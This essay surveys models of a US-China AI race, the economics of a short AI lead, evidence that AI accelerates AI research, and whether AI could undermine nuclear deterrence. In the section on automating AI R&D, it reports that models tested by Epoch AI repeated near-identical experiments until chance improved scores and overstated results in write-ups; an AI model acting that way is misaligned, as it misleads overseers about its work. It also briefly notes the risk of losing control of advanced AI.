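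Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two countries need ways to verify each other's pace. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (September 2026) agrees, and compares such verification to nuclear disarmament. But better monitoring does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two competitors who can each stop for good, and who learn after a delay that the other has stopped. They write about firms but think the model may also apply to the United States and China. If the delay is very long, racing until disaster can become self-enforcing. If it is shorter, each side is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. So when the two trust each other only moderately, slightly better monitoring can destroy an outcome in which both stop at once, and only a larger improvement restores it.

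### Can knowing more about a rival be dangerous?

An older model suggests that it can. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses how much safety to apply, from none to complete. Its score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works properly. If the AI doesn't work properly, everyone suffers a disaster.

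The model also includes enmity, which runs from 0, when a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Their formulas give the risk for three cases. Take two teams with an enmity of 1, and let skill vary over a range twice as wide as safety:

- If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the risk of disaster is zero.
- If each team knows only its own skill, the risk is 33 percent.
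- If both teams know both levels of skill, the risk is 42 percent.

A team that knows neither its own strength nor its rival's has an even chance of winning, so cutting safety would often endanger a win it would have had anyway. A team that knows it is weak rarely wins, so it has less to lose by gambling. When both teams know each other's strength as well as their own, the stronger one always wins, but how safely depends on its lead. If its rival is close behind, it has to cut safety until it is no longer worthwhile for the rival to cut even more.

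Halving the enmity lowers the 42 percent risk to 23 percent. Raising the number of teams from two to five brings all three risks to between 60 and 67 percent. The rule about information has an exception when enmity is low and skill matters little, because it is then safer for each team to know every team's skill than to know only its own.

If this is right, news that a Chinese model has almost caught up could make American developers less careful, even if the news is accurate. But the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their safety level once and never see what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up or pause at any time, and finds that hidden progress makes restraint harder. The longer a firm can conceal its best system, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. I think this second model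 is the better guide to a contest that lasts for years, though a leak about a rival's capabilities just before the finish might still make developers less careful.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that the level of danger matters much as it does in RAND's game. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, both racing and restraint are stable when it is moderate, and only restraint is stable when it is high.

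### If the two countries are not alike

RAND's model treats the two countries as identical, but the United States and China are not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each either pause or race towards superintelligence. It assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and finds four possible situations. If both sides think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause. If both fear it less than they fear losing, both race, and this is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these two cases, they may face a coordination game like RAND's. In the fourth situation, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

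American opponents of a pause worry about that last case. It is unclear whether it fits the US-China race, because China is close behind in model quality but far behind in chips. Roussel and colleagues find that a pause is rational in more cases when neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible or that a sprint would win.

In RAND's model, the two countries also share the same beliefs. Suppose instead that Washington puts the shared cost at 10 and Beijing puts it at 25. Washington then accelerates regardless of what Beijing does. Beijing would prefer that both hold back, but if Washington is accelerating, Beijing expects a payoff of 35 from accelerating and 19 from holding back, so it accelerates too. Both countries therefore race if even one government thinks the danger is small or the prize enormous. Even if both put the cost at 25, each needs to be confident that the other does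 before it will hold back. So in this game too, American talk of a race could push China into one.

A country's speed also depends on its competing companies, not just its government. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models this competition in a scenario where racing at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that outperforms top experts in every field. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing power goes to research, this would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4 percent. One laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less. The percentages depend on the scenario's assumptions, but the model shows why a government can't assume that its companies will slow down when it wants them to.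 Six American companies signed a White House accord on safety audits in September 2026, but Gan points out that it sets no limit on speed.

### If there is no single winner

The last big assumption is that exactly one country builds AGI. If the second country builds its own a few months later, B may not be far below A, and there is much less to race for. It could even be better to come second and copy. In an extreme version of this in Gan's model, every laboratory publishes its discoveries immediately, so nobody can get ahead, and all of them slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real open releases come late and leave things out, so they would have a weaker effect.

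There might also be no human winner. Katja Grace, who has surveyed AI researchers about the risks, wrote in TIME in 2023 that the winner of an AI race may be advanced AI itself. A country that comes first but loses control of its system doesn't receive A.

### The case that deterrence cannot stop the race

During the Cold War, fear of the other side's weapons eventually discouraged both sides from using their own. The Lowy Institute's *The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026) argues that AGI won't produce the same stalemate. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. In 1960, enough American submarines and hardened silos would have survived a Soviet surprise attack to make the attack pointless. On this argument, the first country with AGI could sabotage its rival's systems and lock the rival out of its own networks before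 the rival could respond. A country that can't count on retaliating can't risk waiting, so it deploys an unfinished, unsafe system.

Both governments know that AGI is dangerous, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. The article calls this situation a "suicide region". Because everyone bears the danger but only the winner gets the prize, the danger no longer deters either government from racing.

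This argument is a good account of how a frightened government might think, but it is weaker as proof that the race can't be stopped. It assumes that AGI could disarm a nuclear power almost at once, which is far from certain. It also compares racing only with holding back while the rival races, a case in which RAND's game favours racing too. It leaves out the possibility that both sides hold back, which is stable in that game if the shared harm is large enough, however large the prize. The article itself doesn't recommend racing. It says that more chips and bigger models would only bring the crash sooner, and calls for a fundamental restructuring of the game.

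Deterrence might also work before anyone has AGI. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out an argument that China would sabotage an American superintelligence project to avoid being disempowered, and that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Rendall and colleagues similarly criticise Aschenbrenner, who seems to assume that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a preventive war. A threat of sabotage would lower the expected gain from racing, but it would also create serious dangers.

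### Would racing serve even a selfish country?

Grace has argued since 2022 that a country might not speed up if it thinks speed is dangerous. In AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, she starts with an ordinary arms race, in which a country loses 1 by building weapons and takes 10 from its rival if it builds alone. Building is always the better choice. She then adds a 50 percent chance that if anyone builds, everyone loses 10 instead. Building alone now has an expected payoff of −1, compared with 0 if nobody builds. But if the other country builds, building gives −6 and abstaining gives −10, so each country wants to do whatever the other does.

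With her payoffs, the game is an arms race only while the chance of destruction is below 45 percent. Above 90 percent, neither side should build even if the other does. These thresholds are so high because the game treats losing to a rival and destruction as equally bad. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher, allows for destruction being worse. If destruction is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10 percent chance of it is enough that the race is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more.

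In the post's game, that threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, because nobody loses if nobody builds. It does in RAND's game, because AGI arrives even if both countries are cautious, and one of them still comes second. An agreement not to build superintelligence at all might therefore be more stable than an agreement to build it slowly, provided each side can check on the other.

Grace goes further with an example in which a country should slow down even though its rival is racing as fast as it can. In it, the chance of doom from an unaligned AI, one that doesn't pursue the goals its developers intended, is only 7 percent. The rival spends nothing on safety and is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. If the country puts everything into safety, its chance of coming first falls from 50 percent to zero. It should still do so, because half the benefit of its safety work reaches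 the rival, and making the rival's victory safer is worth more than a 50 percent chance of winning unsafely.

Much depends on that half, because the benefit would disappear if Chinese developers ignored American safety research or if Washington classified it. The example also assumes that a rival's victory would usually turn out fairly well, which many supporters of racing would deny. Grace accepts that the models are flawed, and her main claim is only that small changes in plausible numbers can change whether a country should speed up or slow down.

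When people point out that everyone is obviously racing, she replies that the racers might be making a mistake. In *ai as a trojan horse race*, on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, she imagines cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, so a city doesn't have much reason to want the biggest horse just because other cities are pulling hard.

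## Can a short lead in AI become lasting economic dominance?

How much a country would gain by building AGI first depends on what happens once its rival has it too. If the rival gets there six months later, the winner's extra income might be small and brief. But with some kinds of growth, a six-month lead would produce an enormous difference in income, and with some, that difference might be permanent.

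### Six months under two kinds of growth

If AI capability doubles every year and the follower is always six months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4 and will still be ahead by that factor in ten years. Under any steady exponential growth, a fixed time lag keeps this ratio constant. Whole economies have recently doubled only about every 30 years, so a six-month lead between them amounts to about 1 percent of income.

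Now suppose that growth keeps speeding up, because better AI does the research for the next improvement. A simple formula makes the leader's capability proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the current date and T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. A follower on the same path six months later has a capability proportional to 1/(T + 6 − t), counting in months. Dividing the leader's capability by the follower's gives the leader's advantage:

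| Time left before T | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 2 |
| 3 months | 3 |
| 1 month | 7 |
| 1 week | 27 |

The follower is six months behind in every row, but six months brings more progress in each successive row. This is why Aschenbrenner's case for racing depends on an intelligence explosion.

No real quantity can become infinite, so growth would have to level off before T. If both countries reached the same limit, the follower would get there six months after the leader and the advantage would disappear. The leader's advantage would therefore be huge but brief. To keep it, the leader would have to use that time to get something the follower couldn't get later, or being ahead would have to widen the lead.

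### How a lead could feed itself

RAND's 2026 model of decisive economic advantage looks at leads that make themselves grow. It follows two economies and three gaps between them: x, in the quality of their technology; z, in how widely they use AI; and h, in the hardware they have to run it on. The gaps are logarithms, so 0 means the two are level, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The leader begins with a head start that lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. After that, the gaps change at these rates per year:

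- Technology: λx·x + β·z
- Use: ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h), where the last term applies only if z is larger than h
- Hardware: μ·y + λh·h

The income gap is y, which in the simplest case is x + z. The three λ terms describe how the size of each gap affects its own growth. If λx is −0.14, copying and catch-up research halve the technology gap in about five years. If λx is positive, better technology helps the leader pull further ahead, as in an intelligence explosion.

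The other terms describe how the gaps affect each other. β is how much the leader learns from using AI, and ρ is how strongly improvements in technology widen its use. μ is how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware, and τ is how much a hardware shortage limits use. In a shortage, the leader learns only from the AI it can run, so the technology gap responds to h instead of z.

A lead can grow without limit in this model in three ways. An intelligence explosion is enough by itself.

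A lead can also grow through a flywheel, in which use improves the technology and better technology brings more use. With plenty of hardware, the lead grows when β × ρ is greater than λx × λz. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, so that each gap would halve in about three and a half years if left alone, and their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If they are both 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the lead grows, even though the follower copies just as fast.

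When hardware is scarce, the leader can spend its extra income on more chips, run more AI, learn more from it and become richer. This requires β × μ to exceed λx × (λh + μ). If λx and λh are −0.2 and μ is 0.1, β must be above 0.2. A chip shortage slows the leader at first, but it can eventually keep the follower out, because the follower can't afford as many chips.

Something like this reinvestment is already happening inside the AI industry. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 covered. More revenue pays for more computing power, but these revenues are still small next to a national economy, and the model requires the whole country's income to pull away.

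### What RAND's simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so RAND ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In half the runs investment responded quickly to higher productivity, and in the other half it responded slowly.

The lead eventually faded in 20 to 24 percent of runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If two economies start level, one has to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year to open a gap that large in 20 years. With a tenth of its income, a leader that rich could spend ten times the follower's entire annual output on hardware.

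In the remaining runs the lead was growing, which counts as a decisive economic advantage by RAND's definition, but after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer.

The length of the head start mattered less than one might expect. With quick investment, lengthening it from 3 months to 24 raised the share of cases with a hundredfold gap from 46 percent to 62 percent. In the middle of RAND's range, a three-month head start puts the leader's technology only about 13 percent ahead. So in this model a short lead can become lasting dominance if the conditions for it to grow are already in place.

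Those conditions nearly always included an intelligence explosion. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had a positive λx, and these took about ten years on average. Another 80 runs got there more slowly through hardware reinvestment, and two through the flywheel alone. A flywheel usually runs short of hardware as use expands, and from then on reinvestment matters more.

### Why these shares are not probabilities

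These shares depend on the ranges RAND chose, so the results don't amount to a roughly even chance that the winner of the race ends up 100 times richer. RAND drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 percent of runs had self-reinforcing progress built in from the start. All of those runs diverge, because nothing in the model can cancel a positive λx. More than half of the other runs converge.

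Roughly 2,500 of the runs had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (78 percent) reached a hundredfold gap. Roughly 1,500 had a negative λx, and 82 of those (about 5 percent) did. Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that progress will be self-reinforcing (a positive λx) would therefore get about a 13 percent chance of a hundredfold gap from the model, and someone who thinks the chance is 50 percent would get about 42 percent.

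Even the 78 percent is probably too high. For the top of its range for λx, RAND assumed that only the leader automates AI research. It also assumed that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of that progress matters to the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after others have copied what they can. This gives a value of about 0.5, which RAND holds fixed for 20 years. But a rival half a year behind would presumably automate its own research soon afterwards. The leader's edge, which might then be much smaller, would come from having started earlier or having more chips.

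A positive λx also has extreme effects over 20 years. If λx is 0.5, the technology gap doubles every 1.4 years. Because the gap is a logarithm, each doubling squares the ratio between leader and follower, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold, then sixteenfold, then 256-fold. In reality, a follower would have more to copy as it fell further behind. RAND acknowledges that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, the gap would grow very large but eventually stop growing.

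At the other end of the range, RAND's fastest catch-up takes more than two years to halve the technology gap. That may be slow for AI, since rivals have been matching frontier models quickly, but x covers technology across the whole economy, not just AI models.

Two other assumptions in the model make dominance easier. The first is that AI can replace human workers perfectly, with each unit of AI labour producing between one and 16 times as much as a person. In an appendix, RAND relaxes the first assumption and finds that deploying more AI adds less to output while people still do an important share of the work. This slows divergence but doesn't rule it out. The second assumption is that nobody misuses or loses control of the AI, so the model describes the gains from a race that has gone well. RAND says none of this is a forecast.

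### Can a follower recover once it is far behind?

RAND took the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, restarted them from the point when the leader first became five times richer than the follower, and let the follower respond. In full-stack denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, supply chains and infrastructure. In ecosystem containment, it tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table shows the share of runs in which the response kept the gap below a hundredfold for the rest of the 20 years.

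| How the lead grew | Follower's response | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Full-stack denial | 3% | 6% | 12% |
| Intelligence explosion | Ecosystem containment | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| No intelligence explosion | Full-stack denial | 30% | 68% | 93% |
| No intelligence explosion | Ecosystem containment | 10% | 15% | 19% |

During an intelligence explosion, these measures reduce the leader's benefits from its technology but don't stop the technology from improving itself. When strong denial fails, it delays the hundredfold gap by just over a year. Starting earlier helps, but even then strong denial succeeds only about a quarter of the time. Without an intelligence explosion, the follower can interrupt the feedback loop at several points, and strong denial delays the gap by about seven years even when it fails.

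The last two rows rest on only about 80 runs. It is also hard to see how a country with a fifth of its rival's income could cut that rival off from chips. Today the leader is the one restricting chip sales. A follower might have more success withholding a few materials or parts that only it can supply, or acting with allies, but RAND's model does not include allies.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

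Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone, by growing until it produced more than 99 percent of the world's output.

Davidson starts from the idea that AGI and robots would let an economy turn output into more workers. More workers produce more output, which can be used to make still more workers, so growth gets faster as the economy gets bigger. If two isolated countries follow his formula and one starts at twice the size of the other, the larger one will be six times the size of the smaller by the time the smaller has grown by two thirds. He notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much, and without that acceleration the argument fails.

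Trade makes it harder to turn a lead into dominance. If the United States has 25 percent of the world economy and all other countries trade freely with each other, their combined economy is larger and outgrows the United States. So a country, or a group of countries trading among themselves, needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks this is plausible. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

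No country can make everything it needs. A country that left the semiconductor supply chain would have to rebuild steps that now take place all over the world. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut everyone's output to a third for a while. But if economies were doubling every year or faster, the loss would not last long, and the leader could also separate from other economies gradually.

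The objection he takes most seriously is that other countries will copy the leader's technology. Countries behind the frontier have often grown faster than those at it, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century, because adopting a technology is easier than inventing it. Suppose an American company's AI shows workers in Germany how to convert their existing factories to make robots. The American company may earn a lot, but the robots and the factory that will build the next generation of them are in Germany. Most of the world's workers and machines are outside the United States, so most of the new physical technology might be too.

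To prevent this, Washington would have to keep American companies from making profitable sales abroad, even while they competed with each other and with Chinese companies. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leader could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to prevent copying. He thinks the most likely version is a group of American allies extending today's export controls to shut out authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try to prevent copying.

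Davidson's argument doesn't fit a short lead very well. A six-month lead in models won't by itself raise a country from a quarter of the world economy to more than half. Either growth has to be fast enough to do that within months, or the leader has to keep its rivals from catching up for years. Existing alliances avoid this problem because they already have more than half of the world economy, but then the advantage comes mostly from having allies.

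A country might make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space that nobody owns yet. These resources are vast, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If the country claimed most of the solar system while it was ahead, it would still have those resources after its rivals caught up in technology. It is unclear whether it could claim more than its share, since other countries would see what it was doing. A country with 60 percent of the world economy might get 60 percent of the new resources, which would make its existing share permanent without increasing it.

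In an appendix, Davidson asks whether a single company could do all this. It would need more physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion. If it started with $1 trillion and a nine-month monopoly on the best AI, it would have to double its factories and robots every month. Davidson first thought this unlikely, but later said it was more plausible if the company had already been through an intelligence explosion in software.

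### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Whether a short lead lasts depends largely on whether AI progress reinforces itself. The most direct evidence from inside an AI company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team from METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025.

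The estimate is quite uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current speed-up to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how strong the case is.

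A doubling of the overall pace of AI progress would mean that AI is multiplying researchers' work by much more than two, according to a calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Models improve through better methods and more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' contribution has to rise by the square of the speed-up in methods, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough estimate for today is ten times. Anthropic employees informally put it at about 12.

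If better models speed researchers up further, progress could compound very quickly. Cotra says a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR has also analysed OpenAI's figures for how well its models predict text they haven't seen, a basic measure of a model before its later training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that prediction error has been falling seven times faster since about February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

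Both results have less dramatic explanations. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's later doubling may be the same jump, arriving about a year later. The lower figure of 1.4 for the whole industry fits this quite well. To explain OpenAI's figures, gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that the company had struggled for two years to scale up this kind of training. Once it solved the problem, two years of ordinary human research could have produced gains all at once. gw doesn't insist that this is right, but considers it the leading explanation.

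Which explanation is right matters for the race because a follower can also make a one-off jump, whereas compounding would be much harder to match. The difference should be visible during 2027, because progress would settle at a faster, steady pace after a one-off jump but keep speeding up each quarter if the gains compound.

AI has produced less impressive results in tests where it works alone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI gave two models 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a new training method. The models had to match the gains from a recent human invention they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 15 percent of those gains after an adjustment for its method's slowness, and Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both repeated nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups overstated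 the results. Newer models that had been exposed to the human method did better but still fell short of its gains.

This is consistent with METR's findings, because an AI that writes code and runs experiments can save researchers a lot of time without having a good idea of its own. But it does suggest that people still supply something essential, and while they do, there is a limit to how much AI can speed up its own development. The models Epoch AI tested on its task were also a few months old, which is a long time at the current pace of progress. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models scored 65 percent on a set of Epoch AI's own everyday tasks.

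AI is probably speeding up AI research substantially at the leading American companies, but it is too early to tell whether the effect is compounding. None of this evidence shows whether being ahead makes a country pull further ahead, which is what RAND's λx represents. If Chinese companies get the same help from their own models six months later, the lag stays the same. But they may get less help, because using AI to do research takes chips and China has far fewer.

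### How a lead leaks away

A follower can copy the leader's work in several ways, and they are not equally easy to stop.

Competitors can learn from a published announcement even when it leaves out the details. Davidson says OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, made similar systems much easier to build, partly because it included a graph showing how performance improved as the model used more computing power to answer. He also says DeepSeek developed R1 by copying and improving on American training methods.

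Companies now guard such information more carefully. Anthropic told METR that it made redactions to protect information that could speed up other developers. But companies also have reasons to publish. When OpenAI released figures on how well its models predict text, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepted that they would show competitors where the company stood, but said that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). An agreement to slow down would probably require more disclosures of this kind, so a government that wants both an agreement and a secure lead will have to give up some of one for the other.

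Anyone with access to an AI model can train another on its answers, which is called distillation. A company can block suspicious accounts, but the only sure way to prevent distillation is to stop selling access. The company would then grow more slowly, because it would lose the revenue that pays for its next data centre and, in RAND's model, some of the learning that comes from wide use. One compromise is to sell older models and keep the newest for research, which leaves both customers and rivals a few months behind.

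Theft is the quickest way to catch up, because stolen model weights can erase a six-month lead in a day. Davidson thinks spying and hacking are both hard to block.

Researchers who change employers take what they know with them, including which ideas failed, which can save a rival months. Secrecy rules can slow this down, but engineers still remember how the last model worked.

**Products.** A country that exports chips or robots has to assume that someone will take them apart.

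These leaks mostly spread knowledge and do much less to close a gap in hardware, so America's lead in computing power may last longer than its lead in models.

Leaks may also become rarer. A commenter replying to Davidson on the forum LessWrong, under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, argues that once AIs do the research, hardly any humans will know the important secrets. There would be few people to bribe or hire away, and a human spy couldn't join a team made up of AIs. The leader's more advanced AI would also make its systems much harder to hack. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a head start of years, or maybe only months, could outgrow the rest of the world if nobody attacked or embargoed it.

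This is a good reply for research, and it would make λx positive just when that mattered most. But it applies only after AI has taken over nearly all of the work, which Epoch AI's experiment suggests has not happened yet. Until then, many people know the secrets. The reply also doesn't address the robots in Germany, because the leader has to sell its inventions, or use them where others can see them, to earn money from them.

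### What does the winner do next?

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, Gwern asks people who want to race what the United States would do with its lead if it built AGI a year, or at most two, before China. China would then know that AGI can be built and have a good idea how, and it would start a crash programme to catch up.

Gwern considers what the US could do with a short lead in AGI. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a huge scale, try to have rival AGIs banned and bomb the ones that ignore the ban, or share the technology to placate China. It could also do nothing special and enjoy 10 percent growth until China's AGIs arrive. Gwern doubts that governments would carry out any of the drastic plans, and thinks they would probably settle for something easier that solved nothing. Gwern also argues that asking the AGI for a better idea is not a plan if everything it could suggest is already on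 the list.

The atomic bomb is a comparable case. The Manhattan Project lost its original purpose once it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious bomb project. The United States finished the bomb anyway, which guaranteed that the Soviet Union would want one, and it had no acceptable plan for keeping its monopoly.

Faster growth during a one-year lead in AGI would be a large gain for the United States, but it would not bring dominance by itself. If the American economy grew by 30 percent in a year when only the United States had AGI, and China's grew by 5 percent, the United States would end the year about 24 percent richer relative to China than it began. China's growth would take off once it had AGI too.

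One answer to Gwern is Aschenbrenner's proposed deal, in which the winner shares the benefits and the loser accepts limits on dangerous systems. That might work, but the loser could get better terms by waiting until it had caught up, unless the winner could credibly threaten something worse. Davidson's answer is to block copying until the winner has outgrown everyone else, which would take far more than a year at any growth rate economists have seen. The winner could also put everything into chips and AI research in the hope that its lead starts to grow on its own. RAND's results suggest that this could work if progress is self-reinforcing and the rival can't copy it. But the hundredfold gaps take about ten years on average to appear, and a rival that sees one coming has most of that time to respond.

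A short lead is therefore unlikely to bring lasting economic dominance unless AI research compounds much faster than anyone has yet shown, or the leader stops its rival from catching up. Export controls can help do this, but the surer methods on Gwern's list are acts of war, and whether a country could risk them against a nuclear power is a military question.

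## Could the leader disarm or coerce a nuclear-armed rival?

The United States and China can each destroy the other's cities without first defeating its armed forces. Whichever country led in AI would have to take that ability away from the other before it could dictate terms, no matter how rich the lead made it. People disagree about whether AI could do this and how long it would take.

### Why retaliation is the test

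A country has second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive a surprise attack to do the attacker unbearable damage. Silos are easy to find, but they are hard to destroy. Submarines and truck-mounted launchers depend on staying hidden, because they are easy to destroy once found. Since the defender needs only a few weapons to survive, the attacker has to destroy nearly all of them.

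The political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea as an example in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). It has about 7 percent of the US population and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny compared with theirs. Before it had nuclear weapons, North Korea would have needed a great power's protection against a determined invader. Now its own missiles are enough, and its government has not given them up even though the United States has thousands more warheads. So even a country a hundred times poorer than its rival has not lost decisively while it can still retaliate.

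Fearon compares war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can outbid a stronger one if it cares more about the outcome, and it usually cares most about its own survival.

### Two conditions for a decisive military advantage

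Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out what would have to be true for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage:

1. It brings an extremely rapid leap in military capability. If weapons improved gradually, other states could build their own superintelligence and keep up, or interfere with the project before it was finished.
2. It undermines the rival's ability to threaten nuclear retaliation.

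They say the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would meet these conditions, but they don't claim that it would. Meeting both at once looks much harder than meeting either one alone. The known ways to undermine a nuclear deterrent need huge numbers of satellites, interceptors and underwater drones, which take years to build and are hard to hide. A sudden leap is easier to imagine in software, but software alone probably can't destroy a rival's missiles.

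### What a disarming strike would take

The most detailed argument that AI could make such a strike possible comes from Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. The attacker would have to do six things at about the same time:

- prevent launch on warning, in which the defender fires as soon as its sensors detect an attack
- find and destroy the submarines
- find and destroy the mobile launchers
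- destroy the silos, which takes almost a direct hit
- intercept any missiles that survive
- overcome its own leaders' reluctance to use nuclear weapons

Pimpale thinks some parts of disarming a nuclear-armed rival are already getting easier. Submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories can travel 2,000 km in ten minutes, which leaves the target little time to launch on warning. More accurate missiles could destroy silos with much smaller warheads, so a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, and leaders might be less reluctant to order it.

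The main obstacle to building a missile shield has been cost. In Pimpale's example, a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so the defender runs out of money first. If AI did most of the engineering, the interceptor might cost $100,000, and building the shield would make sense. Pimpale expects AI to be able to cut the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

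But the example assumes that the interceptor's cost falls a hundredfold. A tenfold fall would bring it down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. These figures are only illustrative, but the argument also depends on the rival's costs staying the same, and a rival half a year behind would soon have cheap engineering too.

Even a tenfold saving may be optimistic. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, in which research, development and administration make up roughly half to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold fall would also require the cost of making and launching the rockets to drop by 70 to 80 percent. Pimpale points out that the price of parts includes a lot of engineering too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its physical components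 may cost only a few thousand.

Fearon doubts that an attacker could ever be confident of success, even with all the hardware in place. An attacker with an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would get all of them only 37 percent of the time. Even at 99.9 percent, there is a one in ten chance that at least one launcher would survive to hit back. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because one software fault could spoil the whole attack. Nobody can test such a strike in advance, either.

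### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

A moving submarine sometimes leaves a surface wake that radar satellites can detect. Lidar satellites, which measure depth with pulses of light, might find even a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface, but only in clear weather. Both would give only occasional sightings, so Pimpale thinks underwater drones would have to follow the submarines until the strike. Radar satellites could also track mobile launchers, which China and Russia have and the United States does not.

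The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a suitable radar constellation in 2028. An OpenAI paper on international security describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Before the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines was deployed, the science would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of the class's service. A navy trying to find the submarines would still have to turn that science into satellites and drones.

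The defender could respond with decoys. Fearon cites Edward Geist, who argues that combining data from many sensors to pick out the real targets may be impossible for any computer. An approximate answer might be enough for most military problems, but a disarming strike needs a nearly perfect one. The defender could also keep missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Qinghai, where an enemy's ships and drones couldn't follow them.

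### Missile defence

A good missile shield would make the rest of the strike easier, because it could intercept missiles launched from the few targets the attacker missed. Pimpale envisages tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. So many would be needed because at any moment most would be over the wrong part of the Earth. The United States considered a similar system in the 1980s and dropped it because of the cost, but is now pursuing the idea again with its Golden Dome programme.

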